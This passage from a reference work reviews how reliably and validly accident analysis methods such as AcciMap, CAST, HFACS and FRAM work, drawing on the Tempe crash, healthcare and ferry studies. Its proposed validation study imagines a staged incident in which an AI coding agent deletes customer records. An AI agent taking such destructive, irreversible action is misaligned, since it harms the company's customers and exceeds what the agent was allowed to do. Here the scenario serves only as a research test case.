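Suppose two analysts each make an AcciMap of the same accident, using the same list of 37 factors. Any factor could have an arrow to any of the other 36, which gives 37 × 36 = 1,332 possible links. Each analyst draws 40 links, and 12 links appear on both maps. One way to compare the maps is to treat the first as a prediction of the second and check whether the prediction is correct for each possible link.

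| | Second analyst drew the link | Second analyst left it out |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst drew the link | 12 hits | 28 false alarms |
| First analyst left it out | 28 misses | 1,264 correct rejections |

The terms come from signal detection theory. They are slightly misleading here because a "false alarm" is a link that only the first analyst drew, and nobody has established which analyst is right.

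Researchers use these counts to calculate several measures:

- The hit rate is hits / (hits + misses). Here it is 12/40 = 0.30, so the first analyst drew 30 percent of the second analyst's links.
- The false alarm rate is false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections). Here it is 28/1,292, or about 0.02.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts. With H for hits, M for misses, FA for false alarms and CR for correct rejections, it is (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)). Here it is (12 × 1,264 − 28 × 28) / (40 × 1,292), or about 0.28. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship and −1 means complete disagreement.
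- Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The analysts agree on 95.8 percent of the possible links, counting those that both left out. Two people who each drew 40 links at random would agree on about 94.2 percent. Kappa is therefore 0.016/0.058, or about 0.28.

Kappa and the Matthews coefficient match in this example because both analysts drew the same number of links.

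Nearly all of the 95.8 percent agreement comes from links that neither analyst drew, so it overstates how closely their maps match. The false alarm rate is low for the same reason. The other measures are more informative. Random drawing would have produced only about one shared link, so 12 is much better than chance. Even so, 70 percent of each analyst's links were missing from the other's map.

Kappa works only if analysts choose from a fixed set of options. When they write down factors in their own words, nobody can count the factors that both left out. Researchers then usually report a simple overlap, such as the number of factors both analysts named divided by the number that either named. In the example that would be 12/68, or 18 percent. The same two maps can score 96, 30, 28 or 18 percent, so it is unsafe to compare figures from studies that used different measures.

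### Thirty analysts and the Tempe crash

The most detailed comparison of AcciMap and CAST used the Tempe crash. Hulme and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, recruited people who worked in safety or related fields, and 30 of them provided complete results from two sessions four weeks apart. At each session, they learned AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, the newer method that attaches factors to a network of tasks. They practised each method in small groups on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, then had an hour to apply it individually to the Tempe crash.

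To measure intra-analyst reliability, the researchers compared each participant's first and second attempts. To measure inter-analyst reliability, they compared the second attempts of ten of the more experienced participants with each other.

To isolate the effect of the methods themselves, the researchers gave the analysts a list of contributory factors for each method. The analysts did not have to find the factors, so each analysis consisted of two tasks.

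| Method | What the analysts received | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 37 factors, eight levels and a map of the actors | Place each factor on a level | Draw causal links between factors |
| CAST | 17 factors and a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms | Assign each factor to a mechanism | Classify it as a type of control or feedback failure |
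| AcciNet | 35 factors and a finished network of 19 tasks | Attach each factor to a task | Classify it by type |

The next table gives the main results. The figures for different analysts are medians and those for the same analyst are means.

| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different analysts, Matthews coefficient | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Different analysts, hit rate on first task | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
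| Different analysts, hit rate on second task | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Same analyst, Matthews coefficient | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Same analyst, hit rate on first task | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Same analyst, hit rate on second task | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Hulme and colleagues regarded a coefficient of 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong, and wanted a hit rate above 0.8. None of the three methods came close to 0.8. CAST did significantly better than the other two when different analysts used it, but the three were almost equal when analysts repeated their own work. Hulme and colleagues therefore suggested that practitioners consider CAST, particularly if they work alone or in small teams.

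Results were worst for AcciMap's causal links. Two analysts typically had only about a quarter of their links in common, and people redrew only about a third of their own links four weeks later. Only four of the 30 reached a hit rate of 0.6 on this task. This is a serious problem because the arrows contain the explanation. In the Tempe fragment, for example, an arrow runs from Uber's lack of a safety department to its decision to cut the crew. An analyst who left it out would still list both factors, but would have less reason to think a safety department could have prevented the cut.

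With CAST, analysts matched each other's classifications (0.56) better than their own earlier ones (0.43). But the first figure covers only ten experienced analysts, just after their second round of training, while the second compares the work of all 30 before and after that training. Many of them may have changed their answers because of what they learned. If so, the intra-analyst figures understate how consistent a fully trained analyst would be.

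The difference between the methods is also less certain than the statistical tests imply. The tests treated each method's 90 comparisons between analysts as separate observations, but these came from only ten people and were 45 pairs counted in both directions. One analyst with unusual habits would have affected 18 of the 90 comparisons.

### Would CAST keep its lead without the aids?

Nearly all of CAST's lead over AcciMap comes from the second task. In the first, where analysts only had to put factors in the right place, CAST's hit rate was 0.61 and AcciMap's was 0.57. In the second, CAST users classified each factor using a ready-made scheme, while AcciMap users chose arrows between factors from 1,332 possibilities. The closest CAST equivalent to choosing arrows is deciding who controls what and where feedback should flow, and the researchers had already done that by drawing the control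 structure. The experiment therefore shows that analysts agree better when they sort factors than when they link them, but it is weaker evidence about the complete methods.

Hulme and colleagues accept that CAST and AcciNet would have scored lower if the participants had drawn their own diagrams. For example, a CAST analyst who omitted the state of Arizona, or treated the operator and the software as one controller, would assign the factors differently from a colleague who did neither.

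A finished diagram can't be the whole reason for CAST's lead, because AcciNet's users had one too and their coefficient was only 0.34. Hulme and colleagues suggest that CAST did better because its control structure represents the system well and its list of failures is simple. The order of the sessions probably doesn't explain the lead. Participants apparently used CAST after AcciMap, when they already knew the crash better, but they used AcciNet even later and its coefficient was still low.

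The length of the lists may have mattered more. Participants had an hour for each method, which gave them about three and a half minutes for each of CAST's 17 factors but just over a minute and a half for each of AcciMap's 37. With AcciMap, they also had to draw the links in that hour. A shorter list may also contain fewer factors that are hard to place. A fairer experiment would use the same factors for both methods and give analysts as much time as they needed.

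Most participants were also new to the methods. Only eight reported medium or high expertise in AcciMap, two in CAST and none in AcciNet, although most were highly qualified and knew about accident analysis in general. The two rounds of training took about six hours in total for all three methods. Experienced users might agree more because they understand the rules better, or less if each has developed personal habits over the years. The study can't show which is true, and Hulme and colleagues recommend a test with highly trained analysts.

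The result is more credible because Hulme and his colleague Salmon, who ran the workshops, had helped to create AcciNet and so had no obvious reason to favour CAST.

Some evidence comes from analysts who did the whole analysis without these aids. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four existing analyses of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Two used AcciMap and two used STAMP, the model behind CAST. The two STAMP analyses had 65 percent of their causal factors in common, against 38 percent for the two AcciMaps. The difference is in the same direction as in the Tempe experiment. But with only one pair of analyses for each method, it could easily come from the analysts, because two people who have similar training and include a similar amount of detail will overlap more whichever method they use.

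An earlier conference version, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017), supports this caution. It found that the recommendations in each study reflected the analyst's focus and knowledge. When Filho and colleagues compared factors across the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8 percent. For the Sewol, changing the method apparently altered the list of causes much more than changing the analyst did.

CAST would probably keep some of its lead without the aids, because it gives analysts a more specific question to ask about each part of the system. The lead could well be much smaller than the gap between 0.49 and 0.31. Nobody appears to have run the obvious test of having several people each draw a control structure for the same accident from the same evidence.

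### Three healthcare teams and one wrong patient

Working in teams doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, Igene, Johnson and Long (2021) trained 15 safety practitioners from Scotland's National Health Service (NHS) for an hour and divided them into three teams of five. Each team had two hours to analyse a case from an American hospital in which a 67-year-old woman who had come in for a brain scan underwent an invasive heart procedure meant for another patient with a similar name. Unlike the participants in the Tempe experiment, the teams had to find the factors themselves, using Branford's guidelines.

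| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors at the front line | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Factors in the organisation | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Causal links | 15 | 31 | 21 |

The only link that appeared on all three maps, from the failure to identify the patient to the wrong procedure, is close to a restatement of what happened.

Some of the differences are less serious than they appear from the numbers. Team A put several staff members' failures to check the patient's identity into one box, so its lower number of factors does not necessarily mean it disagreed about the events. All three teams noticed that the heart department's computer did not exchange information with the hospital's main system, but team B placed this at the front-line level and the other two placed it at the organisational level. A reader counting how often organisational problems contribute to errors would therefore get a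 different result using team B's map than using the others.

The teams agreed more about the front line than about the organisation. The case report contained no evidence about the highest level, influences outside the hospital, so the teams made inferences. Team A suggested inconsistent health technology and the legal implications of consent, team B suggested budget cuts and government targets, and team C suggested waiting times and demand. Waiting-time targets are a familiar pressure in the NHS, but the patient was in the United States. The teams had probably based their inferences on experience from their own workplaces.

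No recommendation came from all three teams, but two teams wanted safety briefings, two wanted better consent procedures and two wanted a review of the computer systems.

A later study, *Development and assessment of the reliability and validity of a proposed Medi-Socio AcciMap* (Igene, 2021), tested whether a list of healthcare categories would make AcciMaps more consistent. Three professionals analysed an overdose of the antibiotic Septra with the standard method, and three others also used the list. For each group, Igene averaged the percentage agreement between every pair of analysts.

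| | Standard AcciMap | AcciMap with categories |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory factors | 39% | 26% |
| Causal links | 16% | 26% |
| Recommendations | 73% | 45% |

The list appears to have reduced agreement, except on links. Some participants were unsure which of the overlapping categories to use, but even when Igene ignored the categories and compared only the factors, agreement rose to just 34 percent. The apparent improvement for links is doubtful because the thesis gives the three pairs exactly the same scores for links as for factors (33, 13 and 29 percent), which may be a copying mistake. With three people in each group, one weak analysis could also lower the scores of two of the three pairs, and Igene reports that one participant in the second group gave too little context for some factors.

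The three people who used the standard method agreed on only 16 percent of their links but on 73 percent of their recommendations, which is the study's most encouraging result. All three, for example, recommended that the prescribing software enforce a maximum dose. A hospital might therefore get similar advice from analysts whose diagrams look quite different. But nobody in the second group recommended a maximum dose, so the advice still depended on either the people or the version of the method.

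These results fit Branford's earlier finding that shared guidelines did not make participants' AcciMaps match.

### Choosing from a list

HFACS users avoid the hardest task, drawing links, because they only choose categories. Early tests gave good results. Wiegmann and Shappell's own study of US civil aviation accidents from 1990 to 1996 found an overall kappa of 0.71. Li and Harris applied HFACS to accidents in Taiwan's air force and found kappas above 0.60 for 14 categories and between 0.40 and 0.59 for the rest. On a widely used scale, kappas of 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 good agreement.

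Adapted versions can do much worse. Olsen and Shorrock tested the Australian Defence Force's adaptation on air traffic control incidents and found only 40 to 45 percent agreement. Because this is a simple percentage, kappa would have been lower still.

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) describes the largest test, in which 125 coders classified 95 causal factors from real accident reports in several industries. The coders were safety professionals who had just taken a two-day course, and they repeated the task two weeks later, according to the journal version (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). The main measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and can handle many coders at once.

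Overall, reliability was acceptable both between coders and when coders repeated their own work. Coders were better at choosing the right level, such as unsafe acts or unsafe supervision, than the right category within it. Five of the 19 categories fell below the minimum standard for both kinds of reliability: skill-based error, decision error, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violation.

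Three of these five are among the four supervision categories, so using HFACS to count how often AI companies fail to oversee their operators would mean relying on some of its weakest categories. The unwatched cabin video at Tempe looks like a clear case of inadequate supervision, but across many such cases it would be safer to count supervision failures as a whole than to split them by category.

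Ergai's test was also easier than normal work. The researchers had already extracted the factors and chosen five for each category, so every factor fit the scheme. Real reports contain factors that fit several categories, like the phone at Tempe, and coders first have to decide what counts as a factor. Agreement would probably be lower if coders started from complete reports.

The classification scheme for Australian outdoor activities shows the same trade-off between detail and agreement. Eleven practitioners twice coded a fixed list of factors from four incident reports (Goode, Salmon and colleagues, 2017, *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*).

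| | 14 broad codes | 107 specific codes |
|---|---|---|
| Different analysts, first attempt | 68.8% | 58.5% |
| Different analysts, second attempt | 73.9% | 64.1% |
| Same analyst | 83.6% | 74.0% |

Agreement between analysts rose by about five percentage points on the second attempt, perhaps because of practice, but agreement on the specific codes was still poor by the researchers' standard. These codes are the least reliable, yet an organisation would need them to know exactly which factors recur.

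Better design can make such schemes more reliable. Nikki Olsen's doctoral research at UNSW in Australia produced recommendations that raised reliability by more than 20 percent at every level of the classification system, according to the university. An unreliable scheme may therefore only need clearer categories, but finding out would take another test, which anyone adapting HFACS for AI incidents should expect to run.

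### Is agreement the right test?

Hulme and colleagues regard reliability as a precondition for validity. If two analysts reach conflicting results, at least one has missed something or included something wrong, and an organisation that acts on the flawed analysis may choose a useless or even dangerous measure. In practice there is often only one analyst, so nobody would have a second result to compare and the error could go unnoticed.

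Some supporters of AcciMap think this is the wrong standard for it. They value the method for leaving analysts free to explore an accident, form new hypotheses and explain them to other people. On this view, two different maps may both be right. An engineer may notice a software flaw that a lawyer would overlook, while the lawyer notices a gap in the rules, and the organisation learns more from having both maps. Hulme and colleagues themselves point out that reliability is a more natural standard for methods that measure one variable than for methods that model how the parts of a whole system interact.

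They object to combining analyses because "aggregating noise produces more of it". If each analyst adds some correct links and some unfounded ones, a merged map contains more of both. In the invented example, the merged map has 68 links, only 12 of which both analysts found. A reader can't tell which of the other 56 are insights. Keeping only the 12 would remove many mistakes, but also every correct link that only one analyst found.

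The intra-analyst results help to decide between these views. If analysts differ because they have different expertise, each should largely agree with their own earlier work. This was roughly true when participants placed factors on the levels of an AcciMap, where the hit rate was 0.76 against their own earlier attempt and 0.57 against other people's. Some of the disagreement about placing factors therefore probably reflects stable differences in how people see the system. For causal links, the hit rates were 0.36 and 0.27. An analyst who redraws only a third of their own links after a month does not have a consistent perspective to complement someone else's. Learning between the sessions may explain part of this inconsistency, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it, because the same learning lowered the hit rate for placing factors much less.

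Combining analyses can still work. *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram* tested another ergonomics method, which is not for analysing accidents. The study found that novices performed only moderately well alone, but that pooling their results into a group model improved both reliability and validity. It recommends that people first work alone, and that another analyst or the group then turns the separate results into one model. Whoever does this can reject weak items, which simple merging does not allow. The objection from Hulme and colleagues therefore applies most strongly to merging that keeps every item.

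In an AcciMap, rejecting weak items would mean asking for the evidence behind each link that only one analyst drew. In the Tempe crash, for example, Volvo's simulations would justify keeping the arrow from the missing emergency braking to the collision, even if only one analyst drew it.

Discussion does not guarantee a consistent result, though. The three Scottish teams, each with five members, produced maps with only one link in common, although Hulme and colleagues suggest that groups might be more consistent than individuals. The team members were beginners with two hours and a case report with little detail. They also worked together from the start, so they had no independent results to compare.

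To test whether pooling works for accident analysis, several groups could analyse the same incident, with members working alone before pooling their results. If the pooled analyses from different groups were much more alike than the individual ones, pooling would have removed noise. If they differed just as much, each group would only have replaced one person's view with its own.

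## Are the results correct and useful?

Analysts can agree with each other and still be wrong. To check a result directly, researchers need independent knowledge of the accident's true causes, which they seldom have, so they have to rely on indirect tests.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert reference analysis | Trained people can use the method as experts do | Whether the experts are right |
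| Agreement between methods | The findings do not depend on one method's questions | Whether both methods have the same blind spot |
| Prediction of later incidents | The factors matter beyond a single case | Whether they caused the original incident |
| Less harm after an organisation acts on the findings | The measures work | Whether the explanation behind them was correct |

A result can be useful even if it is incorrect. For example, a second operator would probably have made Uber's test cars safer even if distraction had played no part in the Tempe crash. Even a correct explanation helps prevent incidents only if someone acts on it.

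### Practitioners scored against experts

The main validity test of these methods is *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained practitioners in AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, had them use all three, and compared their results with expert analyses. They scored the separate phases of each method as well as the whole. The later reliability experiment on the Tempe crash used the same procedure, including the supplied factors, but compared participants with each other.

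All three methods produced weak to moderate correlations with the expert analyses, below the 0.8 the researchers wanted. AcciMap users again did poorly on causal links. Hulme and colleagues concluded that the methods did not have satisfactory validity, and that practitioners need more evidence before they can use the methods with confidence.

CAST had no clear lead here, although its users agreed with each other considerably more than AcciMap users did in the reliability experiment. If both results hold, CAST users must have agreed on some answers that the experts would not have given. The comparison is rough because the agreement figures came from only ten participants.

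Low agreement between analysts also limits their accuracy. When two analysts disagree about whether a link exists, at most one of them can match the answer key. If the answers of a large group correlate with each other at r on average, their average correlation with any single answer key can't exceed √r. Using the medians from the reliability experiment as rough averages, this limit is √0.31 = 0.56 for AcciMap and √0.49 = 0.70 for CAST. Analysts would have to correlate with each other at 0.64 or more to average 0.8 against any answer key, so using a better expert analysis as the key would not have raised either method to 0.8.

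Healthcare workers did somewhat better on part of the task. In *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, Salmon, King and colleagues (2023) trained 67 practitioners in Queensland, who made AcciMaps of an error in giving a patient medication. Judged against expert analyses, the levels they assigned to factors had high validity, but the links they drew between factors had only moderate validity.

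### What an expert reference can test

Comparing a participant's analysis with an expert's analysis made with the same method mainly tests how well the participant was trained in that method. If the expert places the unwatched cabin video at Tempe under operational management and the participant places it under company management, the participant loses a point, even though both know the same fact about the crash. A disagreement about an arrow linking two factors is more serious, because it is a disagreement about what caused what.

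Experts can also miss what the method leaves out. An AcciMap has no time axis, so an expert and a trainee could both omit how the operator grew used to the route, and the trainee would still get full marks for matching the expert. When researchers supply the factors, participants cannot overlook or invent causes, so the study does not test for what are probably the worst mistakes an analyst can make.

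The low scores still matter. If practitioners can't reproduce an expert's analysis after a day's workshop, a company that sends its staff on a similar course shouldn't expect expert results. But we can't tell from the scores whether the training, the method or the reference analysis is at fault. Researchers could learn more by having several experts work separately and measuring how well they agree. They shouldn't expect a beginner to reach 0.8 if two experts' analyses correlate at only 0.6.

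A reference from outside the method would be better still. Analysts could work from early press coverage of an accident, and researchers could then check their results against the full official investigation. Stanton and colleagues unintentionally did roughly this with their early map of the Tempe crash, and an expert using AcciMap on the same evidence might well have repeated their mistake about the street lighting. An official report is a good standard for facts such as the lighting but a weaker one for causes, because the investigators also had to use judgement and, in the NTSB's case, name a probable cause.

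### The 8 percent overlap

Measuring agreement between methods seems to avoid this problem, because neither method's results are treated as the correct answer. Filho and colleagues compared AcciMap and STAMP analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster, using the overlap between the two methods' causal factors as their measure of validity. The overlap was as low as 8 percent. If the two lists are equally long and overlap is the number of shared factors divided by the total number of distinct factors across both lists, only about 15 percent of the factors on each list also appear on the other.

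Some of this gap probably comes from how the methods divide an accident into factors. In the Tempe experiment, CAST produced 17 factors and AcciMap 37, so even if every CAST factor had matched a different AcciMap factor, the overlap would have been only 17/37, or 46 percent. Differences in wording can lower the overlap further. One analyst might write that Uber cut the crew from two to one, and another that managers had no feedback on how a lone operator behaved. A coder could treat these as one problem or two.

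Units and wording seem unlikely to account for the whole drop to 8 percent. The methods also have different purposes, since one identifies contributing conditions and the other identifies inadequate control. Both lists can be correct, because leaving a factor out does not imply that it didn't matter. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that either method produces false causes.

The difference between the two lists is better evidence that each analysis was incomplete. If both lists were correct, anyone who read only one missed most of what was on the other. The difference also affected the advice. Filho and colleagues found that the STAMP analyses gave a wider range of recommendations across several levels of the system, while the AcciMap analyses concentrated on the system as a whole. A ferry operator looking for changes it could make itself might have got more from the STAMP analyses.

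To find out which differences between the two lists reflect errors, researchers could follow up by rewriting both lists as plain statements about the accident and asking each team whether it accepts the other's statements. If a team accepts a statement it had left out, the omission would come from different questions or incomplete work, whereas a statement it rejects with evidence would be a real disagreement. High overlap would not prove the results correct either, because Leveson built on Rasmussen's levels and the two methods may miss some of the same things.

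### What analysts expect and what they already know

Hollnagel and Macleod argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that finding a cause is a psychological and social process, not a logical one, and can never be completely free of bias. Part of the bias comes from the analyst's model of accidents, an effect safety researchers call "what you look for is what you find". A group that compared accident investigation manuals found that all of them assumed complex but linear chains of causes, and mostly directed investigators to the same few areas: people, technology, organisation and information. The causes that investigators find then tend to become the list of problems to fix, so causes missing from the model can go unaddressed.

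The Sewol comparison is consistent with this but can't prove it, because the analysts may have chosen a method that suited their existing views. Analysts' experience can have the same effect as a formal model, as when the Scottish team thought waiting times had contributed to an American hospital's error.

An analyst can reduce this bias by deciding in advance what evidence would show that a factor played no part. For example, an analyst might agree to reject the claim that pressure to cut costs led Uber to reduce its crews if a memo showed that the company expected the change to cost more. Without such a rule, an analyst who believes that commercial pressure causes accidents can apply that explanation to almost any company.

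Knowing how an event ended is a separate source of bias. The Tempe operator's longest glance away from the road came on an earlier lap, and no investigator would have written about it if the trip had ended safely. Her glance just before the collision was much shorter but looks far worse, although she could not have known which glance would matter. Similarly, a fair judgement of Uber's decision to cut the crew depends on what its managers knew at the time and whether they had looked for evidence about operators' attention.

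*Evaluating Advancements in Accident Investigations Using a Novel Framework* offers a way to check finished reports for this hindsight bias. Its framework also covers judgemental language, whether investigators focused on events close to the accident or further back, and whether they used a sequential or systemic model. The researchers piloted it on 16 investigations. Readers can use it to identify a report that judges people by the outcome, but not to find out what the same investigators would have written if the trip had ended without a crash.

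Hindsight bias is a particular problem in tests that score participants against experts, because the experts also know the outcome and a participant who shares their bias scores better. It also affects AI incident databases, because people mostly submit events after something has gone wrong. An analyst who reads only those entries may conclude that a missing safeguard leads to harm, without seeing how many systems lack the same safeguard and run without trouble.

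### Predicting the next incident

A sound analysis should also help predict what will happen elsewhere. If a failure to supervise operators contributed to the fatal Tempe crash, other test fleets where nobody watches the cabin video should have more inattentive operators than fleets where managers watch it. A company could check this without waiting for another fatal crash.

A hospital study offers a model for such a test. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied a method in which a team lists in advance how a process could fail. Two teams applied it to the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' findings with the hospital trust's incident reports, and the teams' maps of the process with observations of actual practice.

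Incident reports are an imperfect check on predictions, since a predicted failure that is missing from them may never have happened or may have gone unreported. A prediction that poor oversight will contribute to future AI incidents is almost certain to be right, but it is too vague to be useful. A fair test would need predictions about which companies or uses will have more or fewer incidents of a given kind.

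Leveson's comparison at the fertiliser plant came closer to a fair test, but it tested hazard analysis. Researchers have done little similar testing of CAST or AcciMap.

### Do investigations lead to less harm?

According to *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, the literature defines a root cause as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents. This implies a testable prediction that similar incidents should become rarer if investigators often find root causes and hospitals correct them.

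The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American healthcare organisations and programmes, has required root cause analysis of serious incidents since 1995. Yet *Rebuilding trust in just culture* reports that researchers have not rigorously studied the process or its effectiveness. It suggests that medical error has not improved, possibly because the method does not produce lasting change. *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients*, published in 2026, says it is still uncertain whether the method prevents repeat incidents.

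Most of the evidence concerns the quality of the recommendations. For example, *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined two years of reports on serious incidents from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong and graded each recommendation as strong, medium or weak. Such grades are reasonable evidence when nothing better is available, and investigators elsewhere have often proposed weak measures. But a hospital may never carry out a strong recommendation, or may apply it to the wrong problem.

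The systemic methods have no better record. Goode and colleagues observed that studies using them had focused on how accidents happen rather than how to prevent them. Young's *The role of human factors in transport accident investigation* lists the validity and usability of causal analysis methods among the remaining barriers to bringing human factors into investigations. Systemic investigations may reduce harm, and there are good arguments that they should, but there is very little direct evidence that they do.

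This is partly because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a hospital group averages four incidents of a particular kind a year. Even if nothing changes, it will have two or fewer in about one year in four by chance, which would look as if the number had halved. If a measure really does cut the average to two, the group will still have four or more in about one year in seven. Organisations also tend to investigate after an unusually bad period, when the numbers would probably fall anyway. A new investigation programme may also encourage staff to report more incidents, which would make a successful programme look like a failure.

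Researchers could deal with much of this by introducing a safety measure at sites in random order and comparing the sites that have it with those still waiting. They could also count something more frequent than the harm. For instance, a self-driving company could count drivers' long glances away from the road, although it would still need evidence that fewer long glances mean fewer collisions.

### A proposed validation study for AI incidents

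Researchers can rerun much of the system involved in an AI incident, which they can't do after a ferry disaster. The design below is this reference's own proposal.

Researchers would stage incidents with planted causes in a simulated company. In one, an AI coding agent might delete customer records after staff switched off an alert and gave a reviewer too much code to check. The researchers would also plant decoys, such as a rule violation that looked suspicious but made no difference. They would then remove each condition and rerun the scenario many times to confirm which ones mattered.

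| Condition removed | Runs out of 100 that end in deleted records | Status in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | |
| The alert was off | 15 | Cause |
| The reviewer had too much code to check | 35 | Cause |
| An engineer broke a rule on file names | 59 | Decoy |

The researchers would need to test causal links in the same way. If an earlier deadline led the reviewer to skip checks, the reviewer should skip checks less often when the deadline is extended. The researchers would also have to remove some conditions in pairs. If the agent could reach the records through either of two unlocked accounts, locking one might change almost nothing, even though locking both would prevent the deletion.

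Analysts who did not know what the researchers had planted would then investigate. The researchers would randomly assign them to use AcciMap, CAST, FRAM or HFACS, and give them equal training and as much time as they needed. Another group would use no named method and write the best explanation they could. If that group did as well as the others, companies would have little reason to pay for training in a method.

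Analysts would start from raw evidence, such as logs, messages, policies and interviews, and would have to find the factors and draw any diagrams themselves. Some in each group would instead get only a press-style account of the same incident, to measure how much accuracy is lost by relying on news reports. To measure hindsight bias, the researchers could prepare two versions of a file that differed only at the end, with the company losing the records for good in one and restoring them from a backup in the other. If analysts criticised the reviewer more harshly in the first version, they would be reacting to the outcome, since the reviewer did the same thing in both.

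Scoring would need care because the methods produce different kinds of output. Assistants would rewrite every analysis as plain statements, and two scorers who didn't know which method had produced them would compare these with the answer key. There would be three sets of scores:

1. Factors. If the key contains 12 causes and an analyst names 15 factors, 9 of them correct, the analyst has found 75 percent of the causes and 60 percent of the named factors are right. Reporting both figures prevents anyone from getting a good score by listing everything.
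2. Links. The same two percentages apply. HFACS users would have no score here because the scheme does not include links.
3. Recommendations. The researchers would put each analyst's top three into practice in the simulation and measure how far the harm fell, both in the original scenario and in a changed version. They would also measure how much useful work the company lost, since a recommendation to switch off the agent would prevent every deletion.

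If an analyst named a cause the researchers hadn't planted, the researchers could test it with more reruns and add it to the answer key if the results supported it. The study would need about a dozen different incidents, because a method might perform best on one only because it suits that incident. The statistics would have to account for differences between analysts and between incidents.

This design could test fewer human causes than technical ones, because a reviewer who has lived through the incident will be on guard the next time, so researchers would need new participants for each rerun. They could stage a company policy or a mock inspection but not the politics behind Arizona's light regulation, and changes that build up over months would be hard to fit into an experiment. AcciMap would therefore get little credit for covering government. Supporters of FRAM might also object that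 accidents can arise from ordinary variation, with no faulty condition to remove. The researchers could partly answer this objection by keeping every condition the same and varying only the timing. For example, the reviewer could take between one minute and an hour to answer in some runs, and always answer within ten minutes in others.

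## What the methods have revealed in healthcare, rail and aviation

Until researchers run an experiment with planted causes, the best evidence about what these methods can find comes from real accidents. Researchers have applied them to train crashes, air accidents and medical errors, usually by reanalysing a finished official report. An analyst who does this can connect the investigators' evidence in new ways but can seldom add to it. It is therefore worth checking whether an analysis found anything the official investigators had not already reported, and whether a simpler method would have found the same causes.

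In the rail and air cases, systemic methods have mostly reorganised the official findings and shown where the investigators stopped asking questions. These methods would probably add more in healthcare, where many official investigations find very little, but hospitals rarely use them.

### Seventy-three published analyses

The 2019 review by Hulme and colleagues covers 73 published accident analyses from 1990 to mid-2018.

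| Method | Studies | Main sectors | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFACS | 43 | Aviation (15), shipping (10), mining (7), rail (6) | Skill-based errors in 53.5% of accidents, a poor organisational climate in 8.9% |
| AcciMap | 20 | Public health (6), outdoor recreation (4), rail and road (4), shipping (3) | On average 13.4 factors on the level for physical processes and people's actions, 3.2 on the level for government |
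| CAST | 6 | One each in rail, aviation, shipping, oil and gas, the military and healthcare | On average 49 flaws in control or feedback |
| FRAM | 4 | Aviation (3), rail (1) | Models with 9 to 95 functions |

Only two of the 73 studies were about harm to patients in care: an outbreak of the infection *Clostridium difficile* at English hospitals and a medication error. Most of the other public health studies were about contaminated food or water.

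Whether they used AcciMap, HFACS or CAST, analysts found more causes near the front line than higher up, although supporters promote these methods as a way of looking beyond the front line. Hulme and colleagues think this is most likely because analysts had little information about the higher levels, not because governments and regulators seldom contribute to accidents.

They also point out that users of these three methods concentrated on errors, failures and deficiencies. Rasmussen had argued that accidents arise from normal work, but analysts who used his AcciMap method mostly recorded what had gone wrong. So an analyst can follow a systemic method and still produce something close to a list of faults.

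The pooled HFACS percentages come from 22 studies and 4,456 accidents, but the review counted 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force twice because two papers analysed them. These accidents therefore make up more than a third of the aviation total of 2,813, when they should make up less than a quarter.

The number of causes is also a poor guide to how thorough an analysis was. Of the six CAST studies, the one that listed the most flaws (71) examined a train collision in China that killed 72 people, and its source was a user-edited web page. The one that listed the fewest (14) examined the medication error and used an official report. A train collision involves more organisations than a prescription does, which may explain much of the difference. But CAST also prompts analysts to consider every controller in turn, and they can write something plausible about each one even with little evidence.

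### Three hundred investigations of harm to patients

Investigations done without systemic methods can help show what those methods could add in healthcare. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations by 56 Australian health services, all into incidents in the most serious category of harm. The researchers randomly sampled 100 reports from each of three states, balancing the sample by type of incident and investigation.

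Root cause analysis was the most common method, used in 117 investigations. Another 47 used the London Protocol, which is also based on chains of events, and only four used AcciMap. Almost all the investigators still described their approach as based on systems thinking.

The investigators named 923 contributory factors, about three per incident, but in 70 of the 300 investigations (23 percent) they named none. That may be correct in some cases, because a patient can die even when the staff did everything properly. But this can't explain most of the 70, because Bowditch and colleagues classed only nine of the 300 incidents as having an outcome unrelated to the patient's care.

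The researchers then classified each factor by its level in the healthcare system. They counted 677 classifications at the level of people, which they report as 47 percent of the total. Tools and technology made up 23 percent and the organisation 19 percent. The external environment, which includes government budgets and social influences, made up 2 percent.

These are percentages of classifications, and one factor could have several. Suppose a report names two factors:

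- A nurse missed a warning sign on a confusing chart during a short-staffed shift. This counts once each for people, tools and the organisation.
- A doctor did not read a referral. This counts once, for people.

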